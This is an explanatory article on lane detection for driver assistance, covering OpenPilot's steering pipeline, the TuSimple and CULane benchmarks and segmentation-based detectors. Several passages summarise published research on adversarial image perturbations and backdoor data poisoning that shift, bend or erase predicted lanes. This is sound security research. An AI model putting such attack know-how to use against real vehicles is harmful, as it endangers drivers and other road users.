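# Lane detection in autonomous driving: how segmentation-based and anchor-based detectors work, and how manipulated inputs mislead them

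## From a camera image to a steering command

Lane detection locates the boundaries of traffic lanes in a camera image of the road ahead. Its main uses are driver assistance and detailed road mapping. In a driver-assistance system, a camera behind the windscreen films the road, a neural network turns each image into a few curves, and a controller uses the curves to steer. Each curve represents a lane boundary, which is a painted line or road edge. The ego lane is the lane the car is driving in. The lane geometry is the position and shape of the predicted boundaries.

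Neural networks have dominated lane detection since about 2017, when the top three teams in a public competition all used them, according to *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022). A segmentation-based detector scores every pixel for lane membership and then extracts lane curves from the scores. An anchor-based detector starts with anchors, which are reference lines or image rows, and predicts where a lane boundary lies relative to them. Both types may produce wrong curves if someone alters the scene in front of the camera or tampers with the images used to train the network. How far the car then goes off course depends on the components that turn the curves into steering.

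### The path of one frame

Automated lane centering is driver assistance that steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of the detected lane. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) lists Tesla, Cadillac, Honda, Toyota and Volvo among the makes that offer it, and divides a typical system into lane detection, lateral control and vehicle actuation. The paper examines these steps in OpenPilot, an open-source system from comma.ai that owners install by mounting a dashcam-like device in the car. The version it uses, 0.7.0 from December 2019, is old, but its workings are public in full numerical detail.

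Before detecting lanes, the software crops the frame to a region around the centre that is mostly road surface, because sky, buildings and the car's own bonnet provide little information about lanes. In OpenPilot 0.7.0, the network receives an image 512 pixels wide and 256 high. Nothing outside the crop affects that frame's lane geometry.

The network then predicts points along the lane boundaries, and a fitting step draws smooth curves through them. OpenPilot 0.7.0 predicts three lines: the left and right boundaries of the ego lane, and a driving path. Each line consists of 192 points at intervals of one metre ahead of the car. Every point comes with an uncertainty value, and every line with one confidence value, so a single frame yields (192 × 2 + 1) × 3 = 1,155 numbers. Such a confidence that a candidate boundary is really there is its existence score. The fitted curve is a cubic polynomial,

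y(x) = ax³ + bx² + cx + d,

where x is the distance ahead and y the sideways position. The network also receives 512 numbers carried over from its computation on the previous frame. Lane boundaries hardly change in a twentieth of a second, and this memory steadies the output.

Many research detectors have no such memory and return their curves in pixel coordinates, which a steering controller that works in metres cannot use directly. To connect four published detectors to OpenPilot's controller, Sato and Chen first had to project the curves onto the road plane, as if seen from above. They set up this projection by hand for each scene because the camera position and the tilt of the ground varied. Distant road occupies very few pixel rows, so an error of a few pixels there can become a large error on the ground after projection.

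From the two ego-lane boundaries the system computes a desired path, normally the line midway between them:

y_path(x) = (y_left(x) + y_right(x)) / 2.

If one boundary shifts sideways by a metre, the path shifts by half a metre, or by the full metre if both boundaries shift in the same direction. OpenPilot 0.7.0 reduces this effect slightly by blending the midline with the driving path from the network, weighting each by its confidence. This is only a partial safeguard, because the same network produces both boundaries and the driving path from the same image.

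A controller computes the steering angle needed to follow the path. Some systems use proportional-integral-derivative control, which adds corrections for the present error, the accumulated error and how quickly the error is changing. OpenPilot 0.7.0 uses model predictive control. This method uses the path, the current speed and the current steering angle to calculate where various steering sequences would take the car over the next moments, then selects the one that best follows the path within physical limits. It repeats this calculation for every frame, 20 times a second.

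The last step turns the chosen angle into motion and limits the effect of sudden errors. The actuator receives five commands per frame, one every 10 milliseconds, and each may change the steering angle by at most 0.25°, so the angle can change by no more than 1.25° per frame, however large an angle the controller has computed. Sato and colleagues calculate that even if one corrupted frame led to a demand for 90° at 45 mph, the car would move no more than 0.3 millimetres sideways before the next frame arrived. But the limit applies only to how fast the steering turns, so errors can add up over several frames. Twenty bad frames in a row, or one second of driving, allow a change of 25°. Once the car has begun to turn, the camera turns with it, so the next image shows a different piece of road.

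Some systems combine these steps. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a later OpenPilot network that both detects lane lines and plans the control outputs.

### The driver's part

A human driver is supposed to catch the system's mistakes. The car industry classifies automation on the engineering association SAE's scale from 0 to 5. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public-education handout, lists lane centering alone as Level 1 and lane centering together with adaptive cruise control (which holds speed and distance) as Level 2. Researchers often call even lane centering alone a Level 2 technology, presumably because the two functions so often run together.

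The driver's duty is the same at both levels: the driver is still driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, and must supervise constantly and step in as needed. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, summarizes this in *Levels of Automation* as "You drive, you monitor." According to SAE Update (2022), the association's magazine, carmakers' advertising instead presents Level 2 as a convenience that reduces stress and relieves monotony, and the newest systems at the time already allowed hands-free driving.

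Sato and colleagues take 2.5 seconds as the average time a supervising driver needs to react to a road hazard. In that time OpenPilot 0.7.0 processes 50 frames, and the actuator could change the steering angle by as much as 62.5° if all the errors pointed the same way. At 65 mph the car travels more than 70 metres. The 2.5-second figure also assumes that the driver is paying attention, and *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* points out that even trained operators struggle to stay attentive. After watching automation work well for a fairly short time, people over-trust it and respond more slowly when it fails.

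### How a network learns what a lane looks like

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, with one or more per pixel. A convolutional network slides a small filter, perhaps three by three numbers, across this grid. At each position it multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the filter's numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. A filter can have positive weights in its middle column and negative weights on either side, balanced so that they sum to zero. Such a filter gives roughly zero on plain asphalt and a large value on a thin, bright, upright stripe.

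The grid of these results is a feature map, which shows where one pattern occurs in the image. Later layers apply filters to the feature maps of earlier ones, so their maps can show larger patterns, such as a row of dashes running towards the horizon. Between layers, the network applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative values with zero, because without it the whole stack would be no more powerful than a single layer.

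Nobody writes the weights by hand. By the comparison of versions in Sato and colleagues, OpenPilot 0.7.0 had about 3.8 million of them. Engineers obtain them by training on annotated images, that is, road images on which people have marked the correct lane boundaries. A loss function J(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does: given the weights θ, an image x and its annotation y, it returns one number, for example the average distance between predicted and annotated points. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Training moves every weight a small step η against its slope,

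θ ← θ − η ∇_θ J(θ, x, y),

and repeats this over thousands of images until the loss stops falling. Nowhere in the procedure does anyone define a lane. The annotations are the only definition the network gets, so their quality and coverage set the terms for everything that follows.

### TuSimple and CULane

Most of those annotations in lane detection research come from two public datasets. TuSimple, a developer of self-driving trucks, released its benchmark for the 2017 competition. The images show US highways with two to four lanes at different times of day and in varying traffic, but only in good weather. Each clip has 20 frames of 1280 × 720 pixels, only one of which is annotated. The annotations are polylines, chains of points that give the horizontal position of each boundary at image rows 10 pixels apart.

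Sources disagree on the size of the test set. *Datasets for Lane Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, gives 3,626 training clips and 2,728 test clips. The catalogue entry from TuSimple (2024) gives 6,408 annotated images in all, which would leave 2,782 for testing. Most likely the last two digits of the survey's test figure are swapped.

CULane is much larger and messier. Its 133,235 frames come from more than 55 hours of video recorded in Beijing by six vehicles with different drivers. The frames are split into three sets: 88,880 for training, 9,675 for validation and 34,680 for testing. The test images fall into one normal and eight challenging categories. Annotators drew up to four lane markings per image as cubic splines, which are smooth curves joined from cubic pieces. The dataset also includes a label for every pixel of the training images, which segmentation-based detectors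 need, and a yes-or-no entry for whether each of the four markings exists.

The CULane annotators drew lane markings even where a vehicle hid them or they were not visible at all, judging their position from the context. A network trained on these images learns to place boundaries where no paint is visible, which is the right behaviour in a traffic jam. However, because the network partly infers boundaries from the surroundings, misleading surroundings can cause it to predict them wrongly.

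Neither TuSimple nor CULane contains steering data. Sato and Chen explain that the four detectors they tested work on one frame at a time because CULane does not provide continuous frames and the TuSimple competition allowed less than 200 milliseconds of computation per frame. A high score on either dataset means that the detected lane curves lie close to the annotations in still images.

### Attacks on the image and attacks on the training data

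An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, chosen by optimization or search, that makes a trained model err. Think of a forger who has worked out which extra pen stroke makes a bank's cheque reader take a 1 for a 7. A random ink blot would rarely do the same. The mathematics is that of training with the roles exchanged: the weights stay fixed, and the attacker adjusts the pixels so that the loss goes up. In the simplest version that Chen and colleagues describe,

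x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x J(θ, x, y)),

every pixel value changes by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever increases the loss.

Chosen changes to an image can have a much larger effect than random ones. Chen and colleagues altered the image region around the vehicle ahead and measured how much OpenPilot's estimate of the distance to that vehicle changed. For vehicles within 20 metres, random noise shifted the estimate by 0.30 metres on average, the one-step formula by 18.34 metres, and a method that repeats the step many times by 34.45 metres. Such comparisons depend on how strong each change is. These results concern distances rather than lanes, but the same network also predicts the lane lines.

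Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with training images or annotations so that the trained model behaves wrongly. Poisoning can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen visual pattern or object, called the trigger, is in view. A backdoored lane detector can still score well on a clean test set, because those images don't contain the trigger.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks partly by this knowledge. An attacker with white-box access has the model's internals. The formula above needs such access, because computing its gradient requires the weights. An attacker with black-box access can only try inputs and observe outputs. This is slower but workable, since the attacker can make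 a small change to the input, keep it if the output gets worse, and repeat. Sato and colleagues assume white-box access, arguing that an attacker could buy or rent the same model of car and reverse-engineer its software, as researchers had already done with Tesla's Autopilot. OpenPilot's code is already public.

The last distinction is between open-loop and closed-loop tests. An open-loop test runs the model on fixed, recorded images. In a closed-loop test, the model's output moves the vehicle and so changes the next image. Open-loop results can exaggerate the danger, because a single bad frame barely moves the car. They can also hide it, because small errors may add up or the car may drift to a position from which the detector does worse.

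For closed-loop tests Sato and Chen use the largest lateral deviation over a set period,

max |L_t − C_t| for t ≤ T,

where L_t is the car's sideways position at time t and C_t that of the lane centre. No car had to drive for this. They generated each new image by shifting and rotating recorded ones according to a simple model of the vehicle's motion, a method they took over from Sato and colleagues. Other closed-loop results come from driving simulators or from real cars, and a result from warped recordings is weaker evidence about a real road than one from a car that was on it.

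## Why lane detectors output geometry and not class labels

A controller can only follow a lane if it knows where the lane runs, so a lane detector has to return positions. Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, write the output for an image x as

f_θ(x) = [(l₁, e₁), (l₂, e₂), …, (l_n, e_n)], where l_i = {p₁, p₂, …, p_m}.

Here f_θ is the detector with weights θ. Each l_i is one lane boundary, a sequence of m points in the image, and e_i is 1 if that boundary exists and 0 if it does not. In practice, the network outputs an existence score between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and the software drops those with scores below a threshold, commonly 0.5. A network with a fixed number of outputs can therefore return two boundaries on one road and four on the next.

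An image classifier returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "stop sign". An object detector is closer to what lane detection needs, because it returns a varying number of items, each with a position and a confidence, but it gives each position as a rectangle. The tightest rectangle around a boundary that runs diagonally up the image contains mostly asphalt, and it would fit a straight boundary, a curved one or one along the opposite diagonal equally well. In *Spatial As Deep*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2017) draw the same contrast between ordinary object detection, where boxes are enough, and lane detection, which needs precise curves. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, such as road, car or lane marking, so it follows the shape of the paint. But if all lane pixels share one class, the output doesn't show which pixels belong to the same boundary, and the controller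 can't compute a midline without that grouping.

### Detectors that classify on the inside

The distinction between geometry and class labels is somewhat blurred, because many lane detectors classify something as an intermediate step. Segmentation-based detectors classify pixels, and anchor-based detectors classify candidate lines. Row-wise detectors choose, in each of a series of image rows, the cell most likely to contain the boundary. One could object that a lane detector is just a classifier followed by a step that draws the lines.

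SCNN, the detector by Pan and colleagues, illustrates why lane detectors output geometry and not class labels. The network sorts pixels into four lane boundaries and a background, which gives one score map per boundary. For each boundary whose existence score exceeds 0.5, the software finds the highest-scoring position in every 20th row, joins these positions with cubic splines, and ignores the rest of the map. Thousands of pixels could therefore switch class without moving the curve, if the peaks in the sampled rows stay where they are. But if the peak in even one sampled row jumps sideways, the curve bends, though hardly any pixels have changed class. Lane pixels are also so rare that a network could label everything background and be right about the great majority of pixels without finding a lane. Because of this imbalance, Pan and colleagues reduce the weight of background errors in training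 to 0.4.

SCNN's four lane classes are only numbered positions in the image. In *LanePtrNet*, Cao, Zhu and Qian (2024) point out that a fixed set of classes does not suit intersections and turns, where the number of boundaries varies a lot. They add that many later segmentation-based detectors separate individual boundaries instead.

The only yes-or-no decision a lane detector makes is whether a boundary exists, based on its existence score. An attacker who pushes that score below the threshold removes the whole boundary from the output, much as an attacker might make a classifier miss a stop sign. Everything else the controller receives describes the boundary's position and shape.

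### Curves and keypoints

Curve-fitting detectors are the plainest case, because they output the formula of the curve directly. Tabelini, Berriel and colleagues (2020), in *PolyLaneNet*, describe a network that by default represents each boundary as a cubic polynomial,

x = a₃y³ + a₂y² + a₁y + a₀,

where y is the image row and x the column. (OpenPilot's cubic has the letters the other way round, since it describes the road surface, with x as the distance ahead.) For each candidate the network outputs the four coefficients, a vertical offset that helps to limit the rows in which the curve applies, and an existence score. One further number, shared by all candidates, gives the height of the horizon. A version with room for five boundaries would therefore output 5 × 6 + 1 = 31 numbers per image, and no score map.

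Training penalizes the squared horizontal distance between the predicted curve and the annotated points in each row. This requires matching each output to an annotation. PolyLaneNet numbers the annotated boundaries from left to right at the bottom of the image and assigns each one to the output with the same number.

The coefficients are awkward things to learn. In raw pixel coordinates, changing a₃ by one ten-millionth moves the curve by 34 pixels at row 700 and by less than 3 pixels at row 300. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Efficient Lane Detection via Curve Modeling*, avoid the problem with cubic Bézier curves, which four control points P₀ to P₃ define:

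B(t) = (1 − t)³P₀ + 3(1 − t)²tP₁ + 3(1 − t)t²P₂ + t³P₃, for t from 0 to 1.

The curve begins at P₀ and ends at P₃, while P₁ and P₂ pull it toward them but don't normally lie on it. Each point on the curve is a weighted average of the four control points, so moving one control point by ten pixels moves the curve by at most ten. BézierLaneNet produces 50 candidate curves per CULane image, each with eight coordinates and an existence score. During training, an algorithm pairs each annotated boundary with the candidate that best combines a high score with a small distance from that boundary.

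Feng and colleagues tried both kinds of curve in the same simple network. The Bézier version reached an F1 score of 68.89 on CULane, and the polynomial version reached 1.49, on a scale from 0 to 100 (the end of this section explains the score). Networks can learn polynomials, as PolyLaneNet shows, but according to Feng and colleagues, the likely reason for the low score is that polynomials need heavier layers at the end of the network. Bézier control points are positions in the image, which convolutional networks are good at finding.

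Both curve detectors do worse on bends. PolyLaneNet is accurate near the car but less so towards the horizon, and Tabelini and colleagues suspect that the mostly straight roads in TuSimple have biased it towards straight lines. BézierLaneNet's better version scores 91.59 on CULane's normal images and 62.45 on its images of curves. An advantage of a cubic formula is that it has only four coefficients and cannot produce a sudden kink, so a misleading patch of road has to shift or bend the whole curve.

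Keypoint-based detectors do without a formula and find individual points on the boundaries, which they then have to group. In GANet, the detector that Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022) present in *A Keypoint-based Global Association Network for Lane Detection*, one map scores each location for being such a point. For a point at (x, y), the network also predicts an offset (δx, δy) to the place where its boundary starts:

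(sx′, sy′) = (x, y) + (δx, δy).

GANet groups points into one boundary when their estimates land close to the same starting point. An earlier method links each point to its neighbour, one after another, so a single wrong link can ruin the rest of the line. GANet assigns each point to a boundary independently, which avoids this problem and allows all the points to be processed at once. Its output is again an ordered list of points for each boundary.

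### Errors with a size and a direction

An error in a predicted lane boundary can have a distance and a direction, such as 30 centimetres to the left, unlike the error a classifier makes when it labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Liao and colleagues distinguish three results an attacker might want: all boundaries shift sideways by a fixed number of pixels, a boundary rotates away from its true course, or all boundaries disappear. A detector can also report a boundary that does not exist.

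Someone attacking a classifier can pick a target class, for example "speed limit 80", and make the image score highly for it. Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, note that lane detectors predict no classes, so there is no target label to plant in poisoned training data. The attacker has to invent a whole wrong lane instead, such as a left turn where the road goes right. Han and colleagues also could not use an established way of disguising poisoned images, because it works by altering an image's predicted class. Sato and Chen, who alter input images, have no class to target either. Their attack on four detectors raises or lowers the average location of all predicted boundaries, weighted by the network's confidence in them.

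Geometric output also changes which mistakes matter. Suppose a car is driving in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide, with another lane to its left. If the detector misses the far boundary of that other lane, the desired path doesn't change, because it depends only on the two boundaries of the ego lane. If the detector places the left boundary of the ego lane 60 centimetres too far left, which is a smaller error by most standards, the path moves by 30 centimetres and the steering changes with it.

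Problems arise when a detector misses the left boundary of the ego lane but still finds the next one over. Software that takes the nearest detected boundary on each side would then use one 1.8 metres to the right of the car and one 5.4 metres to its left. The midline between them lies 1.8 metres left of the car, exactly on the boundary the detector missed. Sato and Chen warn of this confusion. Neither PolyLaneNet nor the TuSimple annotations mark which boundaries belong to the ego lane, so when Tabelini and colleagues needed to identify them, they used geometry, taking the two closest to the middle of the image's bottom edge.

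### How the benchmarks score a curve

TuSimple accuracy works row by row. If H is the set of sampled image rows, x_i the predicted column of a boundary in row i and x_i* the annotated one, then

accuracy = (number of rows i in H with |x_i − x_i*| < 20 pixels) / |H|.

A predicted boundary counts as correct if its accuracy reaches 0.85. Tabelini and colleagues let exactly 0.85 pass, whereas Sato and Chen require more than that, which decides the case of 34 good rows out of 40. From the number of correct boundaries follow precision, the share of predicted boundaries that are correct, and recall, the share of annotated boundaries that the detector found. The F1 score combines them:

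F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If an image has four lane boundaries and the detector returns three of them plus one that isn't there, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. The scores are the same whether the missed boundary belongs to the ego lane or to a lane two over.

CULane scores overlap instead. Pan and colleagues draw the predicted and annotated boundaries as lines 30 pixels wide and compute their intersection over union, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. They used a loose threshold of 0.3 and a strict one of 0.5 for a match, and the strict one has become the usual choice. For two parallel lines d pixels apart, measured at right angles, the overlap is (30 − d)/(30 + d), ignoring the ends, so it falls to 0.5 when d is 10. Sato and Chen call the overlap score almost equivalent to TuSimple accuracy. The two do measure much the same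 thing, but the overlap score at 0.5 is clearly the stricter test of a sideways shift.

The size of a measured improvement depends on the overlap threshold. SCNN's method of passing information between rows and columns raised F1 over a plain network by 3.2 points at the loose threshold and by 8.4 at the strict one. *CLRNet* (Zheng, 2022) also uses mF1, which averages F1 over a range of overlap thresholds, so precision beyond the minimum raises the score.

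This scoring can give odd results, as an example with 40 sampled rows shows. Line A runs parallel to the true boundary but 25 pixels to one side in every row. No row is within 20 pixels of the boundary, so the line's accuracy is 0. Line B is exactly right in the 35 rows nearest the car and bends away in the last five. Its accuracy is 35/40 = 0.875, and it counts as correct whether it bends away by 21 pixels or by 400, in either direction. At the 0.5 threshold, CULane's score usually also rejects line A and accepts line B. Line A has an overlap of 5/55, or 0.09, if the boundary runs straight up the image. If the boundary slants at 45 degrees, the two lines are only about 18 pixels apart, measured at right angles, and the overlap rises to about 0.26. Line B has an overlap of about 35/45, or 0.78, if its bent part is about as long as the true one.

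Line B's five bad rows out of 40 can cover about half the length of road in view. Suppose, for illustration, that the road is flat and straight, and that a 3.6-metre lane spans 900 pixels in the lowest row, five metres ahead of the camera, and 90 pixels in the highest, 50 metres ahead. The 35 good rows then cover the road from 5 to about 23 metres, and the five bad ones cover it from about 26 to 50. At 65 mph the car covers the first 23 metres in 0.8 seconds.

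The 20-pixel tolerance also covers more road in higher rows, from 8 centimetres in the lowest row to 80 centimetres in the highest. Line A, which looks parallel to the real boundary in the image, is 10 centimetres off near the car and 1 metre off at the far end. Sato and Chen argue that a car can stay in the middle of its lane despite errors above 20 pixels, as long as the predicted boundaries are parallel to the real ones. This is true if they are parallel on the road, not just in the image. If a detector placed both boundaries of the ego lane 25 centimetres too far out, the midline would be correct, but with the same figures only 10 of the 40 rows would be within 20 pixels. Both boundaries would score 0.25 and count as missed.

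TuSimple accuracy depends little on the far end of the road. Tabelini and colleagues fitted polynomials directly to the test annotations to find the best score a curve of each degree could get. Cubic curves reached 97.84% and straight lines 96.22%. Feng and colleagues list 17 TuSimple results for detectors published up to 2022, and the best, a version of the anchor-based LaneATT from Tabelini (2021), *Keep Your Eyes on the Lane*, has 96.10%, so a detector that drew only straight lines, but fitted them perfectly, would have beaten all 17. The difference between straight lines and cubics is much clearer in lane position deviation, an older measure of the error in the ego lane at both near and far range. In the same calculation, it was 1.512 for straight lines and 0.732 for cubics, where lower is better.

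On attacked images, a detector with a higher score can lead to worse driving. In Sato and Chen's attack tests on recorded drives, SCNN had an accuracy of 0.68 and PolyLaneNet 0.59, but the simulated car strayed 0.48 metres from the lane centre with SCNN and 0.38 metres with PolyLaneNet. The mismatch persisted across tolerances from 5 to 50 pixels and matching thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9.

Measuring error on the road instead of in the image is an obvious fix, but it is not enough by itself. The KITTI road benchmark already measured this way in 2013. According to cvlibs' *Road/Lane Detection Evaluation 2013*, it uses a view from above, fits a vehicle-wide corridor of 2.2 metres into the detected lane, and evaluates the result at 20, 30 and 40 metres. Sato and Chen also averaged the distance between predicted and true boundaries on the road surface. This measure also ranked PolyLaneNet second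 worst under attack, even though PolyLaneNet kept the car closest to the lane centre. They attribute this to distant points, which have the largest errors but affect the steering least.

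## Segmentation-based lane detectors

In a segmentation-based detector, an encoder made of convolutional layers condenses the image into feature maps, and further layers turn these into scores for every pixel. The detector then separates the lane boundaries from one another and draws a curve along each. The best-known designs date from 2017 to 2020 and differ mainly in how they carry information across the image and tell boundaries apart.

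### From image to score maps in SCNN

SCNN, which Pan and colleagues published in 2017 together with the CULane dataset, shrinks each image to 800 × 288 pixels. Its encoder reduces this to a grid of 100 × 36 cells with 128 feature values each. One cell covers 8 × 8 pixels of the shrunken image, or about 16 × 16 pixels of the original frame. A final layer converts the 128 values into scores for the four lane boundaries and the background, and interpolation enlarges the five score maps to 800 × 288. A small side network computes an existence score for each boundary from the score maps.

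Training combines two losses, which Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *RESA*, spell out because they reuse them. The segmentation loss is a cross-entropy, in which every pixel contributes

−w log p,

where p is the probability that the network assigns to the pixel's correct class. A lane pixel with p = 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with p = 0.1 adds 2.30. The weight w is 1 for lane pixels and 0.4 for background. The existence loss applies the same kind of penalty to the four yes-or-no answers.

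The lower background weight only partly corrects the imbalance between lane and background pixels. Pan and colleagues draw the annotated boundaries as lines 16 pixels wide for training. Four such lines through the lower half of the image cover roughly 5% of it, so background pixels outnumber lane pixels by about 19 to 1. With a weight of 0.4, the background still counts about 7.6 times as much as the lanes.

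### Message passing

Lane boundaries are long and thin, and other cars often hide parts of them. Deeper networks use a wider area of the image to compute each score, but Pan and colleagues report that even ResNet-101, a general-purpose network with over a hundred layers, produced messy or discontinuous score maps in difficult scenes. SCNN therefore adds a stage before the final scores, called message passing, in which each row of cells modifies the next.

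Let X(i, j, k) be the value in channel i, row j and column k of the feature map. The downward pass leaves the top row unchanged and then computes, for each row from the second to the last,

X′(i, j, k) = X(i, j, k) + f( Σₘ Σₙ K(m, i, n) · X′(m, j − 1, k + n) ).

K holds the learned weights. The sum covers all 128 channels m of the row above and nine columns, from four to the left (n = −4) to four to the right (n = 4). The function f replaces negative sums with zero. The message to row j comes from X′, the updated row above, which already includes messages from all higher rows. An upward pass and two sideways passes then repeat this in the other directions. All rows in a pass share one set of 128 × 128 × 9 = 147,456 weights.

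A single column with one channel and a weight of 0.5 shows the effect. Suppose the evidence for a lane boundary, from top to bottom, is 2, 0, 0, 0, 1: a clear dash, a gap of three cells and a fainter dash. The downward pass gives

- row 1: 2
- row 2: 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1
- row 3: 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- row 4: 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
- row 5: 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 1.125

Every value in the gap is positive after this pass. An upward pass with the same weight changes the column to 2.73, 1.45, 0.91, 0.81 and 1.125, and the two dashes now form one continuous line.

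If all rows instead passed on their original values at once, the downward pass would give 2, 1, 0, 0, 1 and leave most of the gap empty. When Pan and colleagues tested this parallel version on CULane, it reached an F1 score of 65.2, against 71.6 for the sequential version and 63.2 for the same network without message passing. Adding an ordinary convolution layer instead raised the score only to 64.0, so the gain does not come simply from having more weights. Among CULane's categories, the gain was largest on images with shadows, where F1 rose from 54.7 to 66.9. On roads with no visible line, it rose from 34.0 to 43.4.

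A local disturbance spreads in the same way. Suppose a bright streak on the asphalt adds 1 to the third row, making the evidence 2, 0, 1, 0, 1. The downward pass then gives 2, 1, 1.5, 0.75, 1.375, which changes every row from the third down. The upward pass would spread the change to the rows above, and the change can also move sideways when messages come from nine columns.

Pan and colleagues observed this spreading, which they call diffusion, on Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes. The bonnet of the camera car appears at the bottom of those images, and its label is ignored during training. A network without message passing gave the bonnet area a mix of classes, whereas the network with message passing labelled it as road, because information from the road above had spread into it. The surroundings overrode what was in the pixels. This doesn't prove that message passing makes a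 detector easier to mislead, since the influence of real paint also spreads and may outweigh that of a false mark. Which influence is stronger depends on the learned weights, and only attack experiments, such as Sato and Chen's on SCNN, can measure it.

### Separating boundaries with LaneNet

SCNN separates lane boundaries by giving each its own class. Pan and colleagues preferred this to sorting lane pixels into boundaries afterwards because they expected it to be more robust. But using a separate class for each boundary fixes the maximum number of boundaries in advance and causes problems when the car changes lanes. Suppose the classes run from 1 to 4 from left to right, with the ego lane between boundaries 2 and 3. Once the car has moved one lane to the left, the old boundary 2 has to become boundary 3, but midway through the manoeuvre neither numbering fits.

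Neven, De Brabandere and colleagues designed LaneNet to avoid fixed classes (*Towards End-to-End Lane Detection*, 2018). One branch of the network labels each pixel as lane or background, and the other gives each lane pixel an embedding, which is a list of four numbers. The numbers have no meaning of their own. Training only requires that embeddings be close together for pixels of the same boundary and far apart for pixels of different boundaries.

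Two loss terms achieve this. With C boundaries, N_c pixels on boundary c, embeddings x_i and the mean embedding μ_c of each boundary, they are

L_var = (1/C) Σ_c (1/N_c) Σ_i [ ‖μ_c − x_i‖ − δ_v ]₊²

L_dist = (1/(C(C − 1))) Σ_{a≠b} [ δ_d − ‖μ_a − μ_b‖ ]₊²

where [z]₊ is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The first term pulls a pixel towards the mean of its boundary if it is more than δ_v away. The second pushes two means apart if they are less than δ_d from each other. Neven and colleagues set δ_v to 0.5 and δ_d to 3. A pixel 0.8 from its mean then incurs a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09, and one 0.4 away incurs none.

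These distances make it simple to sort pixels into boundaries. If training has fully succeeded, two pixels on the same boundary are at most 1 apart, and pixels on different boundaries are at least 2 apart. The software picks any lane pixel, groups it with every pixel within a radius of 1, and repeats this with the remaining pixels. Real embeddings are less cleanly separated, so the software first uses mean shift to move the starting point towards the nearest dense group. The number of groups gives the number of boundaries.

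LaneNet fits a cubic polynomial to each group of pixels. Curves are easier to fit in a view from above, but a fixed projection into that view becomes inaccurate when the road slopes, and may project points near the horizon to infinity. Neven and colleagues therefore trained a second, small network, H-Net, to compute the six coefficients of a suitable projection for each image. On their validation images, the mean squared error of the cubic fit was 17.23 without a projection, 9.42 with a fixed one and 5.99 with H-Net's. With the fixed projection, some points could not be fitted at all.

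Clustering and curve fitting add processing time. On a desktop graphics card, LaneNet needed 19 milliseconds per image, including 4.6 for clustering and 2 for curve fitting. In *DALNet*, a paper on detecting railway tracks, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2023) call mean-shift clustering time-consuming and point to a later lane detector that predicts lane centres instead.

Grouping is also harder when many boundaries are close together. In *Learning Lightweight Lane Detection CNNs by Self Attention Distillation*, Hou, Ma and colleagues expected instance segmentation, the type of method LaneNet uses, to do poorly on BDD100K, a driving dataset whose images typically contain more than eight lanes. So on that dataset their networks marked lane pixels without separating the boundaries, which would not be enough for steering.

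### Cheaper context with ENet-SAD and RESA

SCNN's passes are slow because each row or column can be processed only after the one before it. On a grid of 36 rows and 100 columns, the four passes take 35 + 35 + 99 + 99 = 268 steps. Hou and colleagues report that message passing takes up 35% of SCNN's computing time. Their own method, self-attention distillation, moves the extra work from inference to training.

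The method begins with a half-trained network and computes an attention map for each of its later blocks of layers. At every position, the map adds up the squared feature values across all channels,

G(A) = Σ_i |A_i|²,

so it is large where the block responds strongly. Deeper blocks tend to have maps that outline the lanes and the scene more clearly. Training therefore adds a penalty for the difference between the map of each block and that of the next deeper one, which pushes the earlier block towards the later. The total loss is

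L = L_seg + 0.1 L_IoU + 0.1 L_exist + 0.1 L_distill,

where L_IoU penalizes poor overlap between predicted and annotated lane pixels. After training, the software no longer needs the attention maps, so the finished detector runs as fast as before.

Hou and colleagues applied this to ENet, a small segmentation network on which LaneNet is also based. Accuracy on TuSimple rose from 93.02% to 96.64%, and F1 on CULane rose from 68.4 to 70.8. When deeper blocks had to copy shallower ones instead of the reverse, TuSimple accuracy fell to 91.26%. Using the lane annotations as extra targets for the intermediate blocks raised it to 94.69%, a smaller gain than the attention maps gave.

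The resulting detector, ENet-SAD, had 0.98 million weights and took 13.4 milliseconds per image, compared with 20.72 million weights and 133.5 milliseconds for SCNN. It is faster because ENet is small, and the distillation recovers most of the accuracy that a small network would otherwise lose. *Label-guided Attention Distillation for Lane Segmentation* (2023) questions the use of a network's own attention maps as the target, since they can be wrong. Its method first trains a teacher network on the structure of the annotations, then trains the lane detector to copy the teacher's attention.

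RESA also uses message passing but changes the order. In each round, every row simultaneously receives a message from a row a set distance away, and that distance doubles each round. With a weight of 0.5 and messages from one row above, the column from the earlier example becomes 2.5, 1, 0, 0, 1. A second round, with messages from two rows above, gives 2.5, 1.5, 1.25, 0.5, 1. Two rounds therefore fill the gap, whereas SCNN processes the column row by row. The top value rises because RESA treats the grid as circular, so the top row receives a message from the bottom row. This link doesn't correspond to anything on a real road, so the weights learned in training have to compensate for it.

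Zheng and colleagues use four rounds of message passing in each of four directions, for a total of 16 steps compared with SCNN's 268. Their message-passing module ran in 4.0 milliseconds, compared with 44.0 for SCNN's. They also argue that SCNN loses information over long distances, as in the example, where the upper dash adds only 0.125 to the bottom row. Their evidence is weak, because it consists of a few selected images in which SCNN's predictions become imprecise at the bottom.

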